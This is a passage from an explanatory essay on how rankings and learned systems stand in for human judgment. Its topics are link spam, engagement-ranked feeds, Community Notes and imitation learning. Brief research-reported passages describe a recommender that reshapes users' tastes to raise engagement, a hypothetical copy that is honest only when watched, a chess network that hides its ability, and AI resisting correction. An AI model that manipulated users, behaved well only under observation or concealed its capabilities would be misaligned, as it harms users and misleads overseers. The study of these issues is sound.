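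Checking 1,250 sites by hand produced that large improvement, although the same researcher judged both the seeds and the test sites. TrustRank replaces the judgment of everyone who makes web pages with one person's judgment, extended by the links of the institutions he trusted. This puts sites far from those institutions at a disadvantage. A good site that can't be reached by following links from a trusted site gets a score of zero, the same as a spam farm. The researcher also had to leave 43 of the 1,000 test sites unclassified, mainly East Asian sites with no English translation, and an expert can't choose seeds from sites he can't read.

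Comparing the two kinds of score also helps find link farms. If a site scores well when jumps land everywhere but poorly when they land only on known good sites, most of its support probably comes from pages made to support it. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that about 95% of the 25,000 sites they flagged this way were the targets of very large farms. Methods that use only the pattern of links are less reliable, because bloggers who often link to one another can produce the same pattern as an alliance of spammers, though for different reasons.

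### Does search make popular pages more popular?

Even without spammers, ranking by links could reinforce itself, as Music Lab's download counts did. People find highly ranked pages and link to them, which raises their rank further, while new pages remain unseen. This would amplify page makers' initial preferences.

Cho and Roy (2004) looked for signs of this in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*. They downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and counted the links to 7.8 million pages that appeared both times. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start gained more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% gained virtually none.

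Popular pages would attract more links even without search engines, because people who browse by following links also reach them more often. To isolate the effect of search engines, Cho and Roy compared two mathematical models. In one, people find pages only by following links at random. In the other, they find pages only through a search engine that lists the most popular pages first. A new page took 60 times as long to become popular in the second model.

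Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues tested the idea against traffic data in *The egalitarian effect of search engines* (2006). If people only followed links, a site with ten times as many incoming links should get about ten times as many visits. If people only used search, it should get about 63 times as many. The researchers calculated the second figure by estimating from AltaVista's records how quickly clicks fall off down a list of results. Across the 28,164 sites they measured, ten times the links brought less than ten times the visits, so traffic was more evenly spread than it would be in either case.

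Fortunato and colleagues attribute this to people searching for specific things. In the search-only model, every query returns the whole web in order of popularity. A real query about repairing a certain type of accordion returns only a handful of pages, and the first may rank five-millionth overall. When they added the real spread of result counts from 200,000 AltaVista queries, their simulation closely reproduced the traffic data.

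The traffic figures are stronger evidence about search than the 60-fold estimate, which depends on a model that leaves out the content of queries. But Fortunato and colleagues counted visits, regardless of how people arrived, while Cho and Roy counted new links. Search engines could spread visits across many sites while new links, which PageRank is calculated from, continued to go to the famous ones.

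*Quantifying Biases in Online Information Exposure* (Nikolov, Lalmas and colleagues, 2018) analysed 2.4 billion clicks by users of Yahoo's browser toolbar in 2014 and 2015, and separated search from other sources of traffic. Visits were now directly proportional to PageRank, which means that traffic had become more concentrated on popular sites since 2006, though still less than the search-only model had predicted. Nikolov and colleagues suggest that the growth of social media may explain the change. Search engines sent people to popular sites less than social media or email did, but more than a random surfer would. For news sites the differences between platforms were small, and all of them favoured the big outlets.

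### What ranking did to linking

Spam farms were one part of a wider change in what a link meant. In the mid-1990s, links were a by-product of people building the web. Good pages attracted links, so a link was evidence of quality. Once a high rank was worth money, people also made links to raise a page's rank, regardless of its quality.

A hypothetical example illustrates how much damage this can do. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 pages are good, and 80 of these have many incoming links, compared with 45 of the 900 poor pages. A page with many links is then good 64% of the time. If the owners of poor pages learn to build links, and 270 of the 900 now have many, the figure falls to 23%. If the profits then attract newcomers, who publish another 4,000 poor pages and build links for them at the same rate, it falls to 5%. The formula and the good pages stay the same throughout, but the ranking has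 given people a reason to add poor pages and misleading links to the web it was supposed to measure.

By 2010 the newcomers had become an industry of content farms, which paid writers a few dollars an article to cover whatever topics people were searching for and earned money from advertisements on the pages. Each page had to look relevant enough to attract searchers, but if it fully answered their question, they had no reason to click on an advertisement. Google often sold the advertisements, so it was helping to pay for pages that made its own search results worse.

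In a well-known AI safety thought experiment, a machine built to maximize paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Web search can be seen as a mild, real example, though there are good objections to the comparison. A search engine optimizes a proxy for quality, and the web fills up with pages that score well but that hardly anyone wants.

Neither people nor machines can observe the quality of a page directly, so inferring it from something else is not a fault particular to PageRank. But some evidence is much better than other evidence. People largely agree about which search results are junk, so a careful human reader picks up something that the link count misses. It therefore helps to collect more kinds of evidence, especially kinds that are hard to fake without making a better page. Google was already combining more than 100 factors by 2004, according to Cho and Roy. A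 mixture of proxies is still a proxy, however, and while it keeps out amateurs, it leaves larger rewards for anyone skilled enough to beat it.

Google's engineers can also change the search formula whenever they like, without resistance from the system. The AI systems in the thought experiment are dangerous largely because they would resist correction, so web search is a poor model of an AI that escapes human control. Still, spam kept returning because the rewards for producing it remained, even though engineers supervised the system constantly and almost everyone apart from the spammers wanted good results. A spammer could also spend days on one page, while a search engine had to judge billions of pages quickly.

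The most practical objection is that, besides links, search engines can use searchers' behavior, which publishers don't control. If people click on a result and return a few seconds later to try another, the page probably disappointed them. A search engine that records this can find bad results and check whether a different ranking formula would have done better. Spammers could also fake clicks, especially on rare queries, where a few hundred would outnumber the real ones. But on common queries real searchers vastly outnumber spammers, and search companies have a strong reason to look for fraud.

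### Clicks and paid raters

In 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in web search. Evidence in the case showed that its rankings relied heavily on records of users' clicks and on scores from paid human raters. Everyone who searches therefore now contributes judgments to the rankings, mostly without meaning to, alongside the people who make web pages.

Clicks can distort a ranking even when they are all honest. *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (Germano and Sobbrio, 2018) presents a mathematical model in which people search one after another for the answer to a factual question, such as whether to vaccinate a child. Each person tends to choose sites that rank highly, that fit what they already believe, or that seem to report the mainstream view. Each click then raises that site's ranking for later searchers.

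The model has an effect that Germano and Sobbrio call the "advantage of the fewer". Suppose ten sites give the correct answer and one gives a false answer, and 70 of the first 100 searchers want to read the correct one. Those 70 spread evenly over ten sites, so each site gets 7 clicks, while the other 30 all click the false site. The false site now has the most clicks, although most people preferred the correct answer, and its higher rank brings it still more readers. Counting clicks for each answer instead of each site would avoid the problem, but a search engine would first have to recognize which sites give the same answer.

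In the model, ranking by clicks does better than a random order when searchers are well enough informed and don't care too much about having their beliefs confirmed. This resembles Condorcet's condition that voters be right more often than not. Personalized rankings often do worse on factual questions, because one person's good choice no longer helps the next, but they make sense for questions like where to have dinner. The model assumes that searchers draw no conclusions from the ranking and never learn how it works. Germano and Sobbrio expect that sufficiently sophisticated searchers would usually find the truth.

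Paid raters can catch the false site if their instructions require them to check the claim as well as the page's appearance. The instructions then serve much the same purpose as TrustRank's list of 178 trusted sites, and the company that writes them decides what counts as a good result.

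## 2012 to 2026: feeds ranked by clicks and viewing time

During the 2010s, video sites and social networks came to rank what they showed people mainly by engagement, the industry's term for records of what people clicked on and how long they stayed. A search engine can use clicks to judge answers to a user's question, but people often open a video site or social network with no question in mind, so the company has to guess what to show them. Most users rarely rate what they see, but all of them leave a record of their clicks and viewing time.

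YouTube first ranked videos by clicks. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), it admitted that this had rewarded enticing thumbnails on videos that people opened and then abandoned. It changed its suggestions to favour videos that increased total viewing time, including time spent on whatever people watched next. YouTube announced the same change for search in a separate notice and summed up the tests as "less clicking, more watching". The company reasoned that people who watch more are happier with what they find. It added that longer viewing would earn more for video makers, which would be true whether or not viewers were happier.

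YouTube soon stopped relying on viewing time alone. Fortune (2019) reports that the company changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauged from viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

### Facebook's points formula

In late 2017, Facebook's users were liking, commenting and resharing less than before. Metz (2021), in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, uses internal documents disclosed by former employee Frances Haugen to describe how the company devised a new measure in little more than a month. Facebook introduced the measure, called "meaningful social interactions", in early 2018. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a plain reshare 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a substantial comment 30. The company could multiply the total by a number that reflected how close the people involved were, such as 0.3 for strangers.

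To rank a feed with weights like these, a program predicts how likely the user is to take each action on each post, multiplies each probability by the action's weight, and adds up the results to get the post's score. Suppose a user's friend has posted holiday photos and a complaint about a politician.

| Action | Weight | Chance for the photos | Chance for the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 5% |
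| Reaction emoji | 5 | 2% | 8% |
| Substantial comment | 30 | 1% | 3% |
| **Score** | | **0.60** | **1.35** |

The user is four times as likely to like the photos, but the complaint ranks first because comments count so heavily. If a stranger had posted the complaint, its score would fall to about 0.4 and the friend's photos would rank first, provided they kept their full score.

Some of the signals were also ambiguous. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they didn't like, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. Anyone who did so added five points to the post they disliked. Facebook later cut the angry face to 1.5 points and, in 2020, to zero. But the complaint above would still score 0.95 and outscore the photos even if all its predicted emoji were angry faces worth zero.

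To set the weights, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. So the weights partly reflected what kept people posting. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out that the documents mention no survey questions about the content of the posts.

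Interactions, daily use and revenue all rose in 2018. That November, an internal Facebook study found that links from BuzzFeed and other popular publishers got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. By April 2019, several European political parties had complained that engagement with their positive posts and policy posts had collapsed, and that they had shifted to negative posts in response. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own campaigning, but this is still an example of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, because people who wanted attention learned what the formula rewarded and supplied more of it.

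### Why longer sessions can make people worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that the trouble would remain even if a platform cared only about its users' happiness, so haste and the pursuit of revenue would not fully explain it. They compare the platform to the host of a party where a guest has absent-mindedly emptied a bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping that somebody takes it away. If the bowl had held salad, the same conclusion would probably be right.

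Kleinberg and colleagues model a person as two decision-makers. An impulsive side reacts only to the item in front of it, while a reflective side plans ahead and knows about the impulsive one. The person goes through a stream of posts or videos. While the reflective side is interested, each item is worth v to it on average and takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, this interest continues with probability q. Once it ends, the reflective side would like to leave, but after each item the impulsive side goes straight on to the next with probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness".

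A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts until the reflective side has had enough, which takes 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average, each with a net gain of v − W. In the second part the person continues on impulse alone. This lasts p ÷ (1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the parts together gives:

session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

welfare = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

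Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the platform tries out content with different levels of moreishness.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

As p rises, sessions get longer but are worth less to the user. People keep visiting as long as a visit is worth something to them, so sessions are longest when a visit is worth exactly nothing. Beyond that point, the user's reflective side expects a loss, and the user quits the platform altogether. This may be why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

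The platform can't tell from session length alone whether users are worse off. If it improves its content so that q rises to 0.9, with no moreishness, sessions also last 10 items, but they are now worth 10. Moreishness isn't always harmful, either. If the videos that are hardest to stop watching are also better, so that v equals 2 + p, welfare rises from 5 to about 6.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55. It then falls to zero at a p of about 0.9, where sessions are again at their longest.

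The model assumes that only the reflective side's wishes count. This is disputable, because someone who watches silly videos after work and later disapproves may be too hard on themselves. The model can also understate the harm platforms do. It assumes that users correctly foresee how long they will stay, which real people do not always do, so on average a visit never leaves its users worse off than staying away.

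### Asking Twitter's users what they wanted

Viewing records can't show whether a feed exploits impulses, so Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked people directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The second set shows what the user would see from their choice of accounts alone. Users went through both sets in a mixed order, judging each tweet's emotions and politics, reporting how it made them feel, and saying whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

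Milli and colleagues measured the differences in standard deviations, which describe how much the answers typically vary. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Compared with the chronological tweets, the ranked ones expressed more anger (by 0.47), were more partisan (0.24) and were more hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets (0.17).

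Overall, users slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the chronological ones, by 0.06, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. The ranking therefore distorted users' judgments of political tweets, because it put tweets that held their attention above tweets they said they valued more.

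Milli and colleagues simulated what seems the natural remedy, ranking tweets by whether people say they want to see them. They sorted each user's 20 or so tweets by the user's answers and kept the top ten. The resulting feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and the feed contained fewer tweets from political opponents of any kind. People's preference for their own side therefore appears even when they are asked to consider each tweet, so it is not just an impulse that a feed exploits.

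When the researchers broke ties between equally valued tweets in favour of those without hostility, people saw fewer attacks without seeing more tweets from their own side. However, the tie-break reflected the researchers' values, not a request from users. The test may also have offered users few civil tweets from their opponents, because there were only 20 tweets to choose from and half had been selected for engagement. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

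### Do feeds change what people think?

A feed can show people more hostility without changing their minds. Later research has also weakened some familiar accusations against feeds, such as the claim that YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers down a "rabbit hole" to extremist videos. In studies cited by Milli and colleagues, people often reached extremist channels through their own subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many of them were looking for such material.

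The largest experiments on feeds took place during the 2020 US election, when academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarization. In related experiments, they also detected no effect on polarization when they removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources.

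*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023. Active American users of X, formerly Twitter, were paid to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random, and 4,965 finished the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one used X more and moved to the right on several issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one changed none of these opinions. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

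The likely reason is that the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and people keep following these accounts after they turn the ranking off. By the end of the study, people who had switched to the ranked feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not switched. An experiment that turns a ranking off may therefore miss effects the ranking has already had. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that this also complicates their Twitter audit, because earlier rankings had already influenced whom participants followed.

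Only a quarter of participants started on the chronological feed, and people who choose that setting may react differently from those who don't. The shift in opinion also seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents. A political tilt in X's feed may reflect its owner's choices as well as its users' clicks, so it is weak evidence about engagement ranking in general.

Other researchers have changed what a ranking favours instead of turning it off. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 American users of X. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved them down in some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's feeds. People who saw fewer such posts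 felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization, although the margins of error extend almost to zero.

Removing the hostile posts had no measurable effect on how much people used X, liked posts or reposted them. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. If that is typical, ranking by engagement would increase hostility mainly by showing people more politics. This explanation fits poorly with the audit by Milli and colleagues, which found that Twitter's ranking favoured anger even among political tweets.

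The longest test so far gave similar but weaker results. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. Time spent fell by about 20 seconds a day on Facebook and rose by about 20 seconds on X, so a calmer feed need not greatly reduce the time people spend on a platform. But people reported slightly worse experiences, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. The browser extension used in the test worked only on desktop computers, which would have weakened any effect on people who mostly use their phones.

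### Community Notes: agreement between people who usually disagree

One of those five rankings promoted posts that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value. Community Notes, which Twitter launched as Birdwatch in 2021, instead requires actual agreement. Volunteers write short corrections to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate these notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Twitter employees Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the formula that turns the ratings into a decision. It is a small version of the matrix factorization used for films:

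predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Unlike a film recommender, Community Notes uses only a note's helpfulness, which is the same for everybody, and ignores the part of the ratings that viewpoint explains. Each viewpoint is a single positive or negative number. As with the film factors, the program calculates it from ratings alone, without data on who is on the left or the right.

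A penalty on large numbers makes support across viewpoints necessary. The penalty on helpfulness is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoint, so the program attributes ratings to viewpoint whenever it can. Suppose a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, the overall mean is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and their viewpoints are fixed at +1 or −1. If ten raters find a note helpful and all have a viewpoint of +1, its helpfulness is 0.08, and a thousand more such ratings would barely change that. If five of the ten have a viewpoint of −1 instead, its helpfulness is 0.49. A note gets zero if one side rates it helpful and an equal number of raters on the other side rate it unhelpful.

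Under the thresholds that Wojcik and colleagues describe, X displays a note when its helpfulness score reaches 0.40, so only the note with support from both sides would appear. An earlier rule required 84% of ratings to be favourable, and both unanimously praised notes would have passed it.

Condorcet's jury theorem helps explain the rule's appeal, since opponents are less likely than allies to make the same errors. The rule still lets through mistakes that both sides make, and it hides true notes that one side dislikes. The designers accepted the second drawback because they cared more about keeping bad notes off the site. They also excluded raters whose early ratings too often differed from the eventual result, along with people who wrote poorly rated notes. These filters removed about half of all raters, so some contributors have much more influence than others.

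Wojcik and colleagues tested the new formula by showing Twitter users misleading tweets with or without notes. In their first comparison, people who saw notes chosen by the formula were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, against 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. People also rated the formula's notes as more helpful, by about 3 points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. In a later survey of 15,935 people, those who saw notes were 26% less likely to agree with the claim. Some decline is to be expected because the team had picked the formula for doing best in the first comparison, which is an example of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. On Twitter itself, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. The notes changed beliefs and behaviour in the intended direction, but this is only indirect evidence that they were accurate.

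Requiring agreement makes the system slow, and few notes ever appear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) followed 437,396 notes written between late 2022 and mid-2024. Only 10% appeared publicly, and 30% of those later disappeared as their ratings changed. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that successful notes take a median of 6.2 hours to qualify after being written. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that the first note on a misleading health post took a median of 10.4 hours to arrive, and that 88% of notes on such posts never got enough votes for a verdict. These delays are too long for most viral posts. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that only 13.5% of helpful notes are in place by a post's half-life, and that a small fraction of low-quality raters can keep good notes from appearing.

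Small language communities fare worst. *Community Notes* (2025) found that 10.9% of notes reached helpful status in languages with more than 1,000 notes, while 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes had no helpful notes.

The share of notes that succeed has broadly fallen since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that submissions grew 1.59-fold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 while ratings per note fell by 35%, which implies that the total number of ratings hardly grew. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how AI systems now write some of the notes, alone or with people. Notes have become easier to write, but human ratings still decide which ones appear, and it is still as hard to get people with opposing views to agree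 on them.

### Changing people so that they are easier to please

Rankings may misread what people want, but a ranking that optimizes engagement over weeks or months could also gain by changing what they want. Suppose a viewer watches 5 of every 10 videos from a varied selection. A feed of only conspiracy videos would lower that to 4 in the first week, but the viewer would develop a taste for them and watch 7 of every 10 in each later week. A system that optimizes for one week would keep the varied selection. One that optimizes for ten weeks would choose the conspiracy videos, because the viewer would watch 67 of every 100 videos instead of 50.

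Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this incentive in a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The simulated users' tastes shifted with what they were shown and what they expected to see, and some tastes made users more predictable and so more profitable. A recommender that maximized only the next choice scored 5.71 for engagement. One trained by reinforcement learning to maximize long-run engagement scored 7.49, and it drove nearly all users towards the same tastes. Judged by users' original tastes, however, its recommendations scored −0.08, compared with 1.99 for the first recommender. The first recommender also shifted users' tastes, but less.

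The researchers then penalized the long-run recommender for showing content that users would not have valued under their original tastes, or under the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. Its engagement score fell to 5.28, but the value of its content, judged by users' original tastes, rose to 6.21. Neither set of tastes is a perfect standard, because people's tastes also change for good reasons.

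Carroll and colleagues designed their simulated users so that a recommender would be rewarded for manipulating them, and wrote that the extent of manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured". Some of the conditions that could encourage it exist in real systems. YouTube was already counting the views that followed a suggested video in 2012, several large platforms have since used reinforcement learning in their recommenders, and chatbots tuned on user feedback could create a similar incentive. The closest field evidence is an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, in which a few weeks of X's ranked feed changed people's opinions and whom they followed. The new follows remained after the ranking was switched off. But the experiment did not test whether X's algorithm favoured the posts it showed because they changed people or because people were already likely to engage with them.

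## 2010 to 2024: machines trained to copy demonstrations

A demonstration shows what a person did at every step of a task, so it seems a more direct way to pass on human judgment than a click, which shows which item somebody picked from a list. Imitation learning trains a machine to do what people did in the same situation. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, researchers record many situations along with the action a person took in each, and a program learns to predict the action from the situation. The machine then does whatever the program predicts.

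The method is much older than 2010. In the late 1980s a small neural network called ALVINN steered a converted Chevrolet van around Carnegie Mellon University. The 1989 version, which Pomerleau describes in *ALVINN*, learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, not yet from a human driver. Each picture was paired with the steering that would bring the van back to the centre. After half an hour of training, the network drove about as well as a system that had taken many months to program conventionally.

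A later version did copy a driver. In Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a person drove for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour while the network learned to match their steering. The network could then drive the van at up to its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road it had never seen.

But a good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the examples never showed the network what to do when the van had strayed towards the edge. To fix this, Pomerleau made 14 extra images from each camera image by shifting it sideways by up to 1.75 metres, and worked out the right steering for each. Fourteen of every fifteen new examples therefore showed driving that nobody had done. He also threw out some old examples at random, partly to remove moments when the driver had steered badly. Even this early system learned from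 an edited record of human driving, and Pomerleau had to decide what counted as a mistake.

### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much harm these gaps in the record can do. Suppose a task has T steps, each wrong step costs at most 1, and the copy has an average error rate of ε in the situations the demonstrator reaches. If the copy stayed on the demonstrator's route, it would make Tε mistakes on average. But its first mistake may put it somewhere that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it then gets everything else wrong. One mistake can therefore cost up to T steps:

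expected extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, we expect one mistake on the demonstrator's route, and that mistake can spoil up to 100 steps. The bound is therefore 100 wrong steps, which is every step in the task, so it guarantees nothing. For a 10-step task, the bound is only one wrong step.

The copy reaches the bound of 100 wrong steps if all of its errors fall on the first step, because it then gets that step wrong every time and never recovers. If the errors are spread evenly and the copy still never recovers, it gets about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average, far more than the one that a 1% error rate suggests.

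*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The copy does the task itself, and the expert then says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The researchers add these answers to the training data and retrain the copy. After several rounds, the data cover the situations that the copy's mistakes create.

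The bound then falls to uTε, plus a term that shrinks with more rounds. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is at most 1, the bound for 100 steps and a 1% error rate is about 1.

This depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one wrong turn sends a car over a cliff, u can be as large as 100, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain cloning's. The 1% is also now measured in the situations the copy itself gets into, which may be harder than the expert's. Someone has to be available to judge those situations.

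Ross and colleagues tried both methods on a racing game whose track floats in space. The plain copy kept falling off, and more laps from the human driver did not help because the good laps were all much alike. With DAgger, the copy stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the plain copy often got stuck against obstacles because its demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger helped much less with reading handwritten words, where a misread letter affects only a small part of the program's next input. It raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

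The same reasoning applies to judgments about right and wrong as to judgments about steering. A system trained to copy decent people may act decently in situations those people have faced, but the record of their behavior contains little information about the situations that the system's own mistakes will create.

### Matching the acts and missing the reasons

A copy can also fit the demonstrations almost perfectly for the wrong reasons. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it never starts braking, because the light only comes on after it brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake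 for a pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced this in simple video games by printing the player's previous action in a corner of the screen. In Pong, the model given this extra information predicted the expert's moves better but played worse. They also cite a driving experiment by other researchers that compared a network given the car's recent path with one that wasn't. The network given the path matched unseen demonstrations more closely, but drove only about half as far and had about twice as many collisions.

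Researchers usually check a copy by measuring how well it predicts demonstrations it was not trained on, but this check can favour the worse copy. Suppose every honest act in a set of recordings took place in front of witnesses. A copy trained on them might learn to be honest only when somebody is watching, and no test on more recordings of the same kind would reveal this.

De Haan and colleagues propose training a network that can act on many guesses about which features matter, then asking the expert about the situations where those guesses disagree most. In the driving case, the expert would only need to say whether to brake on an empty road when the brake light is lit. This works when somebody can list the candidate features, which is harder for honesty than for driving. The problem is unsolved even in robotics. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to find a coffee cup by looking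 for the bowl that always stood next to it in training.

### Likeness and ability in games

In chess and Go, researchers can measure how closely a program's play resembles a person's separately from how well it plays. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, wanted a program that plays the move a person would play, including mistakes. They first tried weakening Stockfish, a leading chess engine, by limiting how far ahead it could search. This made it easier to beat, but its moves were no more like a person's. The strongest versions predicted the moves of players at almost every level better than the weakened ones did.

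They then built Maia, which learned from human games on the website Lichess and chose its moves without searching ahead. They trained nine versions, one for each band of player ratings, and each was best at predicting the moves of players rated near its band. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that Maia matches 51.6% of human moves on a common test and their own Maia-3 matches 57.1%. No model can match every move, because people in the same position often play different moves.

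Monroe and colleagues also put the new network design into Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learns by playing itself. The engine gained over 100 rating points and beat Stockfish in major tournaments. The same design can therefore imitate an amateur well or play far better than any human, depending on what it trains on.

These programs mostly copy a typical player at a given rating, such as 1,500, though, rather than a particular person. According to *Matilda* (2026), retraining Maia on one person's games raised its accuracy for that person by four or five percentage points, but needed at least 5,000 of their games. A newer method starts from similar players and needs only about 20 games.

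AlphaGo, the Go program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict expert human moves and then improved by playing itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Demis Hassabis and David Silver of DeepMind wrote that Zero was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", as Scientific American reports. DeepMind, which developed both programs, also trained a similar network on human games alone. That network predicted professionals' moves better than Zero did, but Zero became the stronger player within a day of training.

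Human judgments gave the Go program a useful start, but it later turned out not to need them. Removing them didn't change its goal, because the rules of Go define winning. Few human values are defined by explicit rules, so a system that stopped relying on human examples in ethics would need another source for its goal.

Close imitation can also hide ability. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a single network that imitates players of any rating it is given. They looked at positions where it blunders when imitating a weak player but finds the best move when imitating a strong one. They used simple classifiers to check whether its internal state registered 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating, so the network still registered such threats when it blundered.

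Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal state into a move. At the lowest ratings, the network's share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The researchers had chosen positions that the network could already solve at a higher setting, so it did not learn to play better chess overall. But anyone who judged its ability from its play as a beginner would have badly underestimated it.

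### A vote among weak players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that an imitator can be better than the best person it copies. They trained networks on written records of Lichess games by players rated below a set limit. The networks never saw a board or the rules. The network trained on players rated up to 1,000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500.

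The explanation lies in how the network picks a move. It first gives every possible move a probability roughly equal to the share of players who would choose it, then picks one according to a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, it picks moves in proportion to those probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues prove that under their assumptions it then can't outperform the best player it learned from. At lower temperatures it favours likely moves more strongly, and near zero it always plays the most likely one, which is in effect the move that would win a vote among the players.

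Suppose 40% of players find the good move in some position, and the other 60% split evenly between ten different blunders.

| Temperature | Chance of the good move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| Near 0 | 100% |

Condorcet's theorem requires voters to be right more than half the time when there are two options. With many options, the right answer only needs more votes than any single wrong one. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of the facts. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts' errors were random and they rarely gave the same wrong answer.

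Players often make the same mistakes, and the vote amplifies these even as it removes individual blunders. If 45% of players fall for a trap and 40% avoid it, a network trained on their games falls for it 45% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at a temperature near zero.

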